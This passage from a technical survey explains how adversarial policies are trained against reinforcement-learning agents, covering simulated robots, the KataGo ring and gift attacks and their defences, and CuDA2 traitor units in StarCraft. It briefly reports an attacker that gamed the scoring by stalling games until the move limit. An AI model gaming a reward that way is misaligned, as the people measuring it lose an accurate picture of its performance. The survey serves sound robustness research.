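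*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that such attacks still work on victims with low-dimensional observations. More dimensions may make an attack easier, but they aren't always necessary.

### Inside the victim's network

To see how the victim's network responded to different opponents, Gleave and colleagues also recorded its activations, the 128 numbers that its inner layers compute at each step, over 20,000 steps against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent and used it to measure how likely the activations from other games were.

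Activations from games against the attacker were the least likely. Those from games against other normal opponents were nearly as likely as new data from the first opponent, except in Sumo Humans. A separate analysis plotted one kicker's activations in two dimensions. The points from games against the attacker were the most spread out, followed by those from games against a random opponent and then those from normal games.

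The attacker clearly put the victim's network into unusual states, but this does not fully explain why the victim lost. The random opponent made the victim's activations almost as unlikely as the attacker did, yet it won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass. The attacker must have found particular unusual states that lead the victim to act badly.

Gleave told Filan his guess about why the attack works. During self-play, a kicker might learn that the direction a goalie faces predicts which way it will dive, and step the other way. This is sensible against a normal goalie, but if the attacker twists its body much further than a normal goalie does, the kicker may respond so strongly that it loses its balance. Gleave stressed that nobody understood the mechanism well. The victim could partly unlearn the weakness. After Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner against its attacker, a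 new attacker won by tripping it instead.

### Why a reward at the end was enough

The attack is so indirect that a reward given only at the end of the game might seem hopeless, and Gleave thought so too. He told Filan that the idea of training from such a sparse reward came from a co-author, Michael Dennis, who kept trying it. Bansal and colleagues had found extra rewards crucial when they trained the victims on the same games.

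However, the attacker's task was easier than the victim's. The victim, a kicker, had to learn to stand, walk and kick before it could score. The attacker played in goal, and a goalie wins by default if the kicker doesn't score, so it only had to make the kicker malfunction. Gleave expected the reverse attack, by a kicker against a goalie, to be much harder, because the attacker would have to disable the goalie and then get up and score.

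The attacker also had some early wins to learn from. In Kick and Defend, an attacker moving at random won 30–50% of games, so the first batch would have contained many wins and many losses. In You Shall Not Pass, it won less than 1%. Suppose an untrained attacker wins 0.5% of games and each game lasts 500 steps. Gleave and colleagues used batches of 16,384 steps, or about 33 games, so the attacker would win about once every six batches. It trained for about 1,220 batches. A reward this sparse slows learning, but wins are still far more frequent than one in a million games.

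The type of attack probably also helped. A robot lying in a strange position affects what the victim sees at every step, so many of the attacker's actions contribute to a win. When PPO credits all the actions in a game that the attacker won, much of that credit goes to actions that helped. Gleave and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits how their attackers behaved.

The attacker's starting point also mattered. Gleave and colleagues took a normal opponent that already won many games and kept training it against the frozen victim, but the opponent did not improve. Gleave concluded that self-play had settled into a local equilibrium, in which small changes to a player's policy no longer help it. A randomly initialized attacker starts far from that equilibrium and can learn a quite different policy. But Gleave also suspected that the method misses other weaknesses, because most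 of the changes a random network might try will not beat a capable victim.

### What the attack cost

Gleave and colleagues emphasized that an attacker needed less than 3% of the victim's training steps (between 1.5% and 2.9%, depending on the victim). But the victims trained for so long that this share came to twenty million steps, or about 40,000 games of 500 steps each, which Gleave told Filan was "still a lot in absolute terms". That many games is practical in a simulator, where training one attacker took about 8 hours on four processor cores. With physical robots, someone would have to stage all 40,000 games, and many would end in a fall.

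The percentage also leaves out some of the training. Training five attackers per victim took 100 million steps, or 7–15% of the victim's training. Gleave and colleagues also chose PPO's settings through a random search with 100 samples on two of the games. If each sample had trained for the full 20 million steps, the search would have taken at least 2 billion steps, more than any victim's training. They may well have used shorter runs, and one search served all the victims. A tester who reuses their settings can skip the search, but one who attacks a new kind of victim may have to search again.

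The victims were also not especially strong players. Gleave told Filan that they were decent kickers but "not about to win the World Cup". Gleave also said that nobody had yet tried the attack on a program like AlphaGo, which had beaten top human Go players. Gleave expected such a program to be much harder to beat because it looks several moves ahead. An attacker would have to mislead its network even when looking ahead would reveal where a bad move leads.

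## Go programs attacked through search and a sequence of stronger victims

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which looks ahead when choosing moves. Their best attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting but lost to human amateurs.

The attack on KataGo adds two things to the reversed reward so that the attacker can learn against such a strong victim. The attacker searches ahead, using the victim's own network to predict the victim's replies, and it trains against increasingly strong versions of KataGo, starting with weak early ones.

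### The victim and the reward

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores points for the area they control, and White gets an extra 6.5 points for moving second. The player with the higher score wins. The half point rules out draws, so the attacker wins exactly when the victim loses.

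KataGo's network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before moving, KataGo runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. Each step is called a visit, and the number of visits measures how much KataGo searches. Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

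The attacker's network was much smaller than the victim's, with 6 blocks of layers instead of 40, and started from random weights. Wang and colleagues trained it with KataGo's own method instead of PPO. After each batch of games against the frozen victim, the network learned to imitate the moves its search had chosen and to predict who won. It learned only from the attacker's turns, because its task was to beat the victim rather than imitate it.

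### A search that asks the victim's network

Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent judges positions as the searching player does and picks the reply that hurts it most. An attacker that assumed this would never try a trap that a good player could see. In the version Wang and colleagues designed, the search draws each of the victim's replies from the victim's network. On its own turns, it follows the move c with the highest value of

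V̄(c) + α × π(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V̄(c) is the average estimated value of the positions explored after c, and π(c) is the probability the attacker's network gives to c. N is the number of positions explored so far from the current position, and n(c) is the number explored after c. The second term, weighted by the constant α, shrinks as the search explores c, so the search also tries moves it has explored less. The averages and counts exclude unfinished positions in which the victim is to move.

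Suppose a trap gives the attacker an 80% chance of winning if the victim overlooks it and a 5% chance if the victim answers correctly. Ordinary search assumes the victim will answer correctly, so it estimates the attacker's chance of winning at 5%. If the victim's network gives the correct answer a probability of only 10%, the new search estimates that chance at 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 72.5%.

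The search helps with credit assignment because it compares several moves from the same position and accounts for the victim's likely response to each. The attacker still has to learn its value estimates from the results of finished games.

The standard version assumes the victim plays without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. A more accurate version runs a search for the victim at each of its turns, but this multiplies the compute by the number of visits in the victim's search. Simulating a smaller search may be a good compromise. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which their attacker had made a mistake that gave up a win against a victim using a million visits. Simulating 100 visits for the victim corrected three of the five mistakes, and simulating 100,000 corrected all five.

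The attacker must be able to give the victim's network any position, including ones that never arise in a game, and read its move probabilities. This is more than black-box access, but it does not require the weights or gradients. Wang and colleagues call it gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of the program has it. A network trained to predict the victim's moves could replace these queries, though Wang and colleagues expected its training to need a very large number of games. Training against their sequence of victims also required earlier versions of KataGo, which its developers publish, and control over how much the victim searches.

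### How weaker victims make the reward vary

A randomly initialized attacker loses almost every game against the full-strength victim, so its reward is nearly constant. If the attacker gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and wins with probability p, the variance of its reward is

4p(1 − p)

At a win rate of 0.1%, the variance is 0.004, and a thousand games contain about one win. The variance reaches its maximum of 1 at a win rate of 50%, where the attacker has about 500 wins to compare with 500 losses. A curriculum, a planned sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, keeps the win rate near 50% by replacing the victim with a stronger one whenever the attacker wins too often.

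The curriculum for the main attacker had 28 stages. The first 11 used successive versions of KataGo without search, from an early, small network to the one Wang and colleagues wanted to beat. The other 17 used that final network and raised its search budget from 2 to 131,072 visits per move, mostly by doubling it. The attacker moved to the next stage when it won more than 50% of its games, or more than 75% once the victim began to search.

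The attacker also learned from games it lost, because KataGo's method trains the network to make additional predictions, such as which player will own each point of the board, and the correct predictions differ from one lost game to the next.

Later training runs suggest that an attacker makes little progress when a stage is too hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describe one run in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* where the curriculum jumped from an early version of a victim to the final version with 64 visits. The attacker's win rate was 3%, a variance of about 0.12, and did not seem to be rising. More practice against the early version raised it only to 5%. Starting against the final version with 4 visits worked better, and they suspected that doing so from the outset would have saved 420 GPU-days. In another run, even a step from 4 to 8 visits nearly stopped progress, so they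 added stages at 5, 6 and 7. Neither run was a controlled comparison, but both fit the explanation that an attacker needs a reasonable number of wins to learn from.

An attacker may need more than a mix of wins and losses to learn. A copy of KataGo should win about half its games against KataGo with equal search, but when Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from such a copy, its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps. Gleave and colleagues had the same trouble when they started from a normal opponent in the robot games.

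The attacker also changed its strategy during the curriculum. After about 220 million steps, Wang and colleagues' attacker was beating victims that didn't use search by surrounding large groups that were short of liberties. This almost never worked against a victim with 4,096 visits. A different attack that did work emerged later, and the attacker struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million steps.

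### Win rates and training cost

The first attacker Wang and colleagues trained exploited a much simpler weakness. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, and won 99.9% of games. Human players would have agreed to remove the attacker's stranded stones and declared KataGo the winner, but the games were scored under computer rules that KataGo had trained on and was set to follow. Training the attacker took about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. When Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing unless it had nothing useful left to play, the attacker lost every game.

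They repeated the attack against the patched victim, using the 28-stage curriculum. These are the new attacker's results against the same KataGo network without the patch. The attacker used 600 visits per move throughout.

| Victim's visits per move | Attacker wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so chance could shift it by about 12 percentage points in either direction. More search clearly helps the victim, but KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

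The attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single V100 graphics chip. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of KataGo's training computation. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate of KataGo's computation, which lowers the share to 10%. The attacker played one million training games, under 2% of KataGo's 57 million. Its share of games was smaller than its share of computation because games against a victim that searches heavily take a lot of computation. One million games is still about 25 times what each robot attacker needed.

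Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) had developed a similar method in *Approximate Exploitability*, using search and reinforcement learning to exploit a version of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that this attack won 90% of games when the victim did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits, but they could not establish whether the victim was superhuman. The KataGo result is therefore clearer evidence that superhuman play does not prevent such attacks.

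### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The attacker usually wins the same way. It places a small group of stones that looks dead, and the victim surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it. For most of the game, the victim estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. A human beginner could usually save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it.

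KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. When the stones form a ring, the information returns to where it started, and the network counts the same liberties again. In a comment on the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu said he was more than 70% confident in this general explanation. Rings are rare in normal play, so a method that fails on them is still right in over 99.9% of cases, and training does little to correct it.

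Search can keep the victim from losing if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. Wang and colleagues returned to the victim's last chance to win in ten lost games, and 500,000 visits were enough to find a winning move in eight of them. But the attacker adapted to stronger search by delaying the capture. It came an average of 6.4 moves after the victim's last chance when the attacker's curriculum stopped at 256 visits, and 8.4 moves after when the curriculum went up to 131,072. In five positions from games lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

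The attack also worked on programs the attacker had not played during training. It won 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each. Other players have since beaten several more programs this way. A person can exploit the weakness without the gray-box access and million games it took to find it.

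### Defences and new attackers

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer beat KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained it for a further 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For the first new defence, they trained an attacker, then trained the victim against it, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how new attackers did. Each attacker's share of computation includes the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

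| Victim | New attack | Victim's visits | Attacker wins | Attacker's computation as share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
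| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, the victim needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops the victim from capturing back. After Wu added examples of this attack and the newer ring attack to KataGo's training, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the ring attacker's from 65% to 3%. Another attacker, which used a larger ring, then beat the May 2024 network.

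Tseng and colleagues also had to change the reward while training the gift attacker. The attacker had learned to prolong games until the move limit, when the program scored the unfinished board. This may have given the attacker wins in games it would have lost by playing on. When they counted these games as losses for the attacker, the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero when they made the penalty worse than the largest normal loss.

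The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the sole cause of the weakness. Its 467% figure is high because the victim was small and the attacker's total includes the compute used to train the original attacker. The additional training took 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 used to train the victim. Mixed designs may help somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that alternating convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the ring attacker's success rate from an average of 70%, but Tseng and colleagues describe that network as still vulnerable.

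The nine rounds of training gave partial protection. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games when the victim had 4,096 visits, and its progress had stalled. Tseng and colleagues did not conclude that the victim was safe at that level, because the original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a winning strategy. The final-round attacker showed that such strategies still existed.

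Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the nine defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore see faster attack training as one route to a robust Go program, since the victim quickly learned to resist any fixed attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an alternative, MADRID, which searches for situations in which a victim fails and does not train an attacker. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists adversarial policies among KataGo's known weaknesses, but it cites the earlier attacks and does not test new ones.

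## Traitor units in StarCraft and a reward for novelty

The KataGo attacker got useful feedback because it started against weak versions of its victim. Chen and colleagues kept their victims at full strength and changed the attackers' reward instead. In CuDA2 (Curiosity-Driven Adversarial Attack), they added disloyal units, called traitors, to a trained team in the video game StarCraft II. The traitors receive the negative of the team's reward, plus a bonus for pushing their teammates into unfamiliar positions. Chen and colleagues designed the bonus to leave the traitors' best policy unchanged, but their published algorithm doesn't quite do this.

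### The StarCraft test environment

In a full game of StarCraft II, players gather resources, build bases and raise armies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark that keeps only the battles. Every unit in one army is a separate agent that acts on its own observations. The opposing army follows the game's built-in script, which does not learn.

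At each step a unit can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack an enemy. It sees the position, health and type of each unit within a distance of 9, and can shoot up to a distance of 6. It cannot tell a teammate who is out of sight from a dead one. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the learning team.

By default, the whole team shares a reward for damaging enemies, with extra points for kills and for winning. *Shapley Machine* (2025) gives these as 10 points per kill and 200 for a win, with all rewards scaled so that the highest possible return is 20. In a battle against six marines, the game's basic infantry with 45 hit points each, the maximum before scaling is 6 × 45 + 6 × 10 + 200 = 530 points. One marine's shot removes 6 hit points, which is worth about 0.23 points after scaling.

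This reward is much less sparse than one for winning or losing, but it measures something slightly different. A team that kills five of the six enemies and then loses still earns at least 10.4 of the 20 points. Chen and colleagues describe the reward as only the total damage done to enemies, which would make it depend even less on winning.

### What traitors do with the reversed reward alone

Chen and colleagues first trained a team of marines to beat an equal number of enemies. They then froze the team's policy and added traitors to its side. Traitors cannot shoot their teammates, but they can block their way, knock them out of formation and change what the teammates observe. Chen and colleagues call this setting a traitor Markov decision process.

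They attributed the traitors' slow learning to the difficulty of credit assignment. Suppose a traitor bumps a marine out of shooting range. The marine spends the next step walking back and misses a shot, which gains the traitor 0.23 points. Most of the benefit comes later, if the enemy it would have hit survives long enough to kill someone.

With the reversed reward alone, the traitors learned to run away from the fight. Chen and colleagues don't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a traitor near the front helps the victims by drawing enemy fire that would otherwise hit them. Running away is easy to learn and ends that help, but it does little harm to a team that learned to win without any extra units. To do more damage, the traitor would have to come back and disrupt the team, and a clumsy first attempt might only draw fire away from the victims again.

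Chen and colleagues argued that an attacker succeeds by leading its victims into situations they never encountered in training, so it needs to explore such situations well. Their bonus rewards this exploration.

### Measuring novelty with a random network

The bonus uses random network distillation, a method that Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, developed for games with sparse rewards. It takes two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output is meaningless but always the same for a given input. The predictor network trains to match that output on the states the agent has visited. The remaining error measures how novel a state is:

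N(s) = ‖predictor(s) − target(s)‖²

Suppose the target's output for some state is (0.3, −0.8) and the predictor's is (0.1, −0.2). Then N = 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. After training on many similar states, the predictor might output (0.28, −0.75), which reduces N to about 0.003. In an unfamiliar state the error usually stays large, because the predictor hasn't been trained on states like it.

Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, keeping the total number of images constant. The more examples of the other digit they included, the lower the predictor's error was on new images of that digit. The error is therefore a rough substitute for counting visits, which is useful in games where the exact same state rarely occurs twice.

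Many earlier methods rewarded an agent for failing to predict what it would observe next. Such an agent can get stuck watching television static, because static never becomes predictable. The target network avoids this problem because its output depends only on the current observation, with no randomness. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

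*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) notes that the method depends on a suitable initialization of the random target network, and that the novelty signal disappears as the predictor learns to match the target everywhere. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the novelty bonus more consistent.

### Why the input is only the victims' positions

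Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent for the novelty of its own observations, while Chen and colleagues rewarded the traitors for the novelty of the victims' positions. With six victims, the input to the novelty measure is 12 numbers, the x and y coordinates of each victim. Chen and colleagues left out health and shields because these fall during every battle, whatever the traitors do, and would only add noise. They also left out the traitors' own positions, so a traitor earns no novelty reward for moving somewhere new unless the victims move differently as a result.

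Before training the traitors, Chen and colleagues pre-trained the predictor on battles in which the traitors acted at random. The predictor learned the positions that victims normally take and those that result from chance collisions. A traitor then gets little bonus for causing these positions, so it has to displace the victims in ways that random movement rarely does. Without pre-training, even the team's ordinary formation would count as novel at first.

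A novel position might help the team, since a marine that a traitor pushes forward could start shooting sooner. The bonus only encourages traitors to push teammates into unusual positions, and the traitors have to learn from the reversed reward which of those positions hurt the team. Later sections cover two other kinds of reward, one for visiting many states and one for influencing a teammate's actions.

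The attack doesn't need the victims' weights, but training it requires the victims' reward and the positions of all victims, including those a traitor cannot see. A simulator provides this information, but an outsider attacking a real team of robots might have none of it.

### Potential-based shaping

Adding a bonus to the reward can change which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward repeatedly. A traitor with a plain novelty bonus could similarly keep pushing its teammates around without making them lose.

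In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues published a form of bonus that avoids this problem:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before a step and s′ the state after it. The potential Φ gives each state a number, and CuDA2 uses the novelty N as the potential. A traitor gains by moving the victims into a state with a higher potential, and pays when they leave it. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

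[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The traitor cannot change the starting state, so the bonus lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change their ranking.

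Here is an example with three steps, γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2, 5, 4 and 0:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus F | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4 | 0.9 × −1.4 = −1.26 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 (end) | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 0.81 × −4 = −3.24 |
| Total | | | | −2 |

The total is −Φ(s₀), as it should be. If the final state had a potential of 3 instead of 0, the total would be higher by 0.729 × 3, or about 2.19. The traitor could then gain reward by making the battle end with the victims in an unfamiliar position. CuDA2 correctly uses a potential of zero in the last step.

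The bonus can still help, even though its total is fixed, because it changes the timing of the reward. The traitor in the example gets 2.5 points as soon as the victims enter an unfamiliar position and loses those points later. If the potential is fixed, adding the bonus to basic Q-learning has the same effect as setting the initial value estimate for every action in state s to Φ(s). The traitor then corrects these estimates as it learns.

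### Whether the best policy stays the same

The potential in CuDA2 changes during training because the predictor keeps learning while the traitors train. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extends the proof to changing potentials, provided the bonus uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it. The value added when the agent arrives in a state must therefore be the same value subtracted when it leaves.

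They tested this in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a state, that state received a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the potentials never converged. The agent learned more slowly than it did without the bonus, but it still found the shortest route.

Chen and colleagues rely on this result, and their proof uses the same number for both appearances of a state's potential. Their published algorithm does something different:

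1. The units act in state s₀ and reach state s₁.
2. The algorithm computes the bonus γN(s₁) − N(s₀) with the current predictor.
3. It stores the traitors' reward, including the bonus, in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps from which the traitors learn.
4. It trains the predictor on s₀.
5. After the next action, it computes γN(s₂) − N(s₁) with the updated predictor.

The algorithm therefore computes N(s₁) once before the update and once after it. Units move only a short way in one step, so s₀ and s₁ are usually similar, and training on s₀ tends to reduce the error on s₁ as well. The traitor gains the old, higher number and pays back the new, lower one. If Φₜ is the potential in use at step t, the bonuses add up to

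−Φ₀(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ × [Φₜ₋₁(sₜ) − Φₜ(sₜ)]

where the sum runs over the states between the first and the last. The terms in brackets depend on which states the traitor visits, so the bonus no longer lowers every policy's return by the same amount.

Suppose each update reduces the next state's potential by 10%. In the example, the traitor gives back 4.5 and 3.6 instead of 5 and 4, and the total rises from −2 to −1.23, a gain of 0.77. A second route from the same start, through two familiar states with potentials of 1, gains only 0.17. The reduction therefore favors the unfamiliar route by 0.60. If the familiar route reduced the victims' return by 0.5 points more, it would be the better attack, but the traitor would still prefer the unfamiliar one.

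This error is much smaller than the effect of adding the novelty directly to the reward at every step, which would favour the unfamiliar route by 6.7 points. It also shrinks as the predictor stops improving. In practice it may not matter much, but the published algorithm does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. An easy fix is to save N(s₁) when the units arrive and subtract the saved value at the next step.

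Replaying old rewards causes another problem. Suppose two actions in the same state are equally good and both end the battle. The traitor tried the first early in training, when the state's potential was 5, and the second much later, when it was 1. The stored bonuses are −5 and −1, so the second action looks 4 points better. Bahrpeyma explains that storing the original bonuses keeps their sum intact along each original episode, but a batch drawn from the buffer mixes steps from many versions of the potential. The program could recompute both potentials with the current predictor each time it replays a step. The two actions would then get the same bonus, although that bonus would still change as the predictor learned. Algorithms that learn only from fresh play do not have this problem.

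Theorists also disagree about how far the proof extends when a potential depends on the learner's own history. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved that in games that end, a potential may depend on anything, as long as what remains of the sum does not depend on the agent's current action. A repaired CuDA2 would satisfy this condition, since the current state's potential is already fixed when the traitor chooses its action. Bahrpeyma more cautiously holds that such a proof covers the environment and the learner together, not the original environment alone. A similar claim has already failed for a method, proposed in 2015, that turns any advice into a changing potential. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) found that this method can alter the best policy.

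With an exact correction, CuDA2 might also explore less well than the original. Forbes and colleagues give the novelty bonus throughout the episode and subtract the total at the last step. According to Bahrpeyma, corrections of this kind did no better in Montezuma's Revenge than exploring without any bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) introduces a different correction, based on the learner's own value estimates, that kept the benefit of novelty in that game.

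With several traitors, Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee applies to Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The bonus does not add or remove equilibria, but it can change which one the agents reach. In a small coordination game, two agents without a bonus reached the best joint policy less than 10% of the time, and agents with random potentials reached it more often. Even a bonus that preserves the equilibria could therefore lead a group of traitors to a different attack.

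### The experiments

Chen and colleagues made two sets of maps. In one, six victims and one, two or three traitors fought six enemies. The other had eight victims and eight enemies, with the same numbers of traitors. All units were marines. They ran each experiment five times.

They used three learning algorithms, and trained the traitors with the same one as the victims. MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams. VDN and QMIX learn a value for each agent's actions and combine these into a value for the team, VDN by adding them and QMIX with a neural network. They trained for about 20 million steps with MAPPO, as many as each robot attacker had needed, and for about 2 million with the other two. They compared the algorithms using one traitor and six victims, and used QMIX in all other experiments.

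Chen and colleagues compared CuDA2 with three baselines:

- **stop**, in which the traitors stand still;
- **random**, in which they act at random;
- **minus_r**, in which they train on the reversed reward without the bonus.

The first two baselines matter because an extra unit changes what the victims observe even if it does nothing. In SMAC, the number of units also determines the size of each policy's input. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they fitted a policy trained in a team of six to a team of up to nine. If the changed input alone weakened the victims, they should also do worse when the traitors stand still.

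With each algorithm, the six victims won nearly 100% of their battles without traitors, and one CuDA2 traitor reduced their win rate more than any baseline did. Chen and colleagues present these results only as training curves, so they don't give an exact size for the improvement. CuDA2's advantage over minus_r was clearest with two or more traitors, both in the victims' win rate and in the number of deaths on their side. Two or three traitors also did more harm to a team of six than to a team of eight, where they made up a smaller share of the units.

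The number of deaths is a less reliable measure than the win rate because it includes dead traitors. A traitor that stands still until an enemy shoots it adds to the count without harming any victim. This probably puts CuDA2 at a disadvantage, because its traitors tended to avoid being killed.

CuDA2's traitors ran into their teammates at the start of a battle and then moved back and forth at the edge of the victims' sight. Chen and colleagues believe that the collisions broke up the formation and created situations the victims had never practised, after which the enemies killed the victims one by one. The later movement may have worked because a unit can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. A traitor that keeps crossing the edge of the victims' sight would seem to them to keep dying and returning. No experiment tested this explanation.

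In an ablation, Chen and colleagues removed potential-based shaping from CuDA2 and gave two traitors in the eight-victim battle the novelty itself as a bonus. They compared heat maps of where the units spent their time. With the plain bonus, the victims moved over a smaller area and the traitors stayed near the centre of the map. With CuDA2, the traitors left the fight after disrupting the victims. They concluded that CuDA2 was better at both disrupting the victims and keeping the traitors alive.

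This is weak evidence for the shaping. The heat maps show where the victims went but not how often they lost, and the traitors' reward includes nothing for staying alive. Chen and colleagues also did not report tests without pre-training, with the victims' health included in the input, or with a predictor that stops learning, so it is unclear which part of the method produced its advantage over minus_r.

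### How far the results apply

SMAC's battles always start with the same units in the same positions, which may have made the victims easy to disrupt. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the unit's identity, so they could not react to events in the battle. These policies failed to learn on only four of SMAC's 14 maps. On some easy maps they did as well as policies with normal observations, and they often won a battle of eight marines against nine, though less often than those policies.

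Chen and colleagues' victims may therefore have learned something close to a fixed sequence of moves, which an early collision would disrupt. A team that had practised from many starting positions might recover. Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 to require this kind of practice by randomising starting positions and team compositions in every battle. It would be a good test of whether traitors can also defeat a more adaptable team.

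The results are also hard to compare with other work on SMAC. Samvelyan and colleagues ask researchers not to alter the maps, so that scores stay comparable, but Chen and colleagues had to make new ones because SMAC has no maps with traitors.

CuDA2 appears to have no direct follow-up, although Chen and colleagues planned to work on detecting traitors and defending against them. Later research on attacking teams has mostly used other kinds of access. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou altered the victims' observations so that teammates perceived their surroundings differently and could not cooperate. The attack worked in tests across 22 environments, even when the attacker had no access to the victims' policies. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attacks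 one agent and then the teammates that come to its aid, and uses these attacks to train more robust teams. *StarCraft+* (2025) adds an adversarial environment called SC2BA to the StarCraft benchmarks.

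## Exploration bonuses against simulated robots

CuDA2's traitors received a reward throughout each battle. An attacker rewarded only for the result depends even more on exploring well. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues developed IMAP (Intrinsically Motivated Adversarial Policy), which keeps a reversed success signal and adds one of four exploration bonuses. In You Shall Not Pass, a game where a humanoid blocker has to stop a runner, IMAP raised the attack success rate from 60% to 84%. But Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for the original attack, which used no bonus.

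### The reversed success signal

An IMAP attacker gets −1 if the victim succeeds and 0 otherwise. Success means winning the game or, in tasks with only one robot, completing the task. An average reward of −0.4 therefore means the attack succeeded in 60% of episodes. Zheng and colleagues avoided the victim's training reward because it can include terms that an outsider cannot see, such as penalties for large movements.

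The attacker maximizes

J = J_attack + τ × J_bonus

where J_attack is the expected value of the reversed success signal and τ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonuses depend on d(s), the share of time the environment spends in state s when the current attacker meets the frozen victim.

### Four bonuses

The state coverage bonus is the entropy of d, which is highest when the attacker spreads its time evenly over all states:

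J_SC = −Σₛ d(s) × ln d(s)

With four possible states, the entropy is 1.39 if the attacker spends equal time in each, but only 0.17 if it spends 97% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the others.

The policy coverage bonus replaces d with ρ, the sum of the distributions produced by all the attacker's policies so far:

J_PC = −Σₛ ρ(s) × ln ρ(s), with ρ(s) = d₁(s) + d₂(s) + … + d_k(s)

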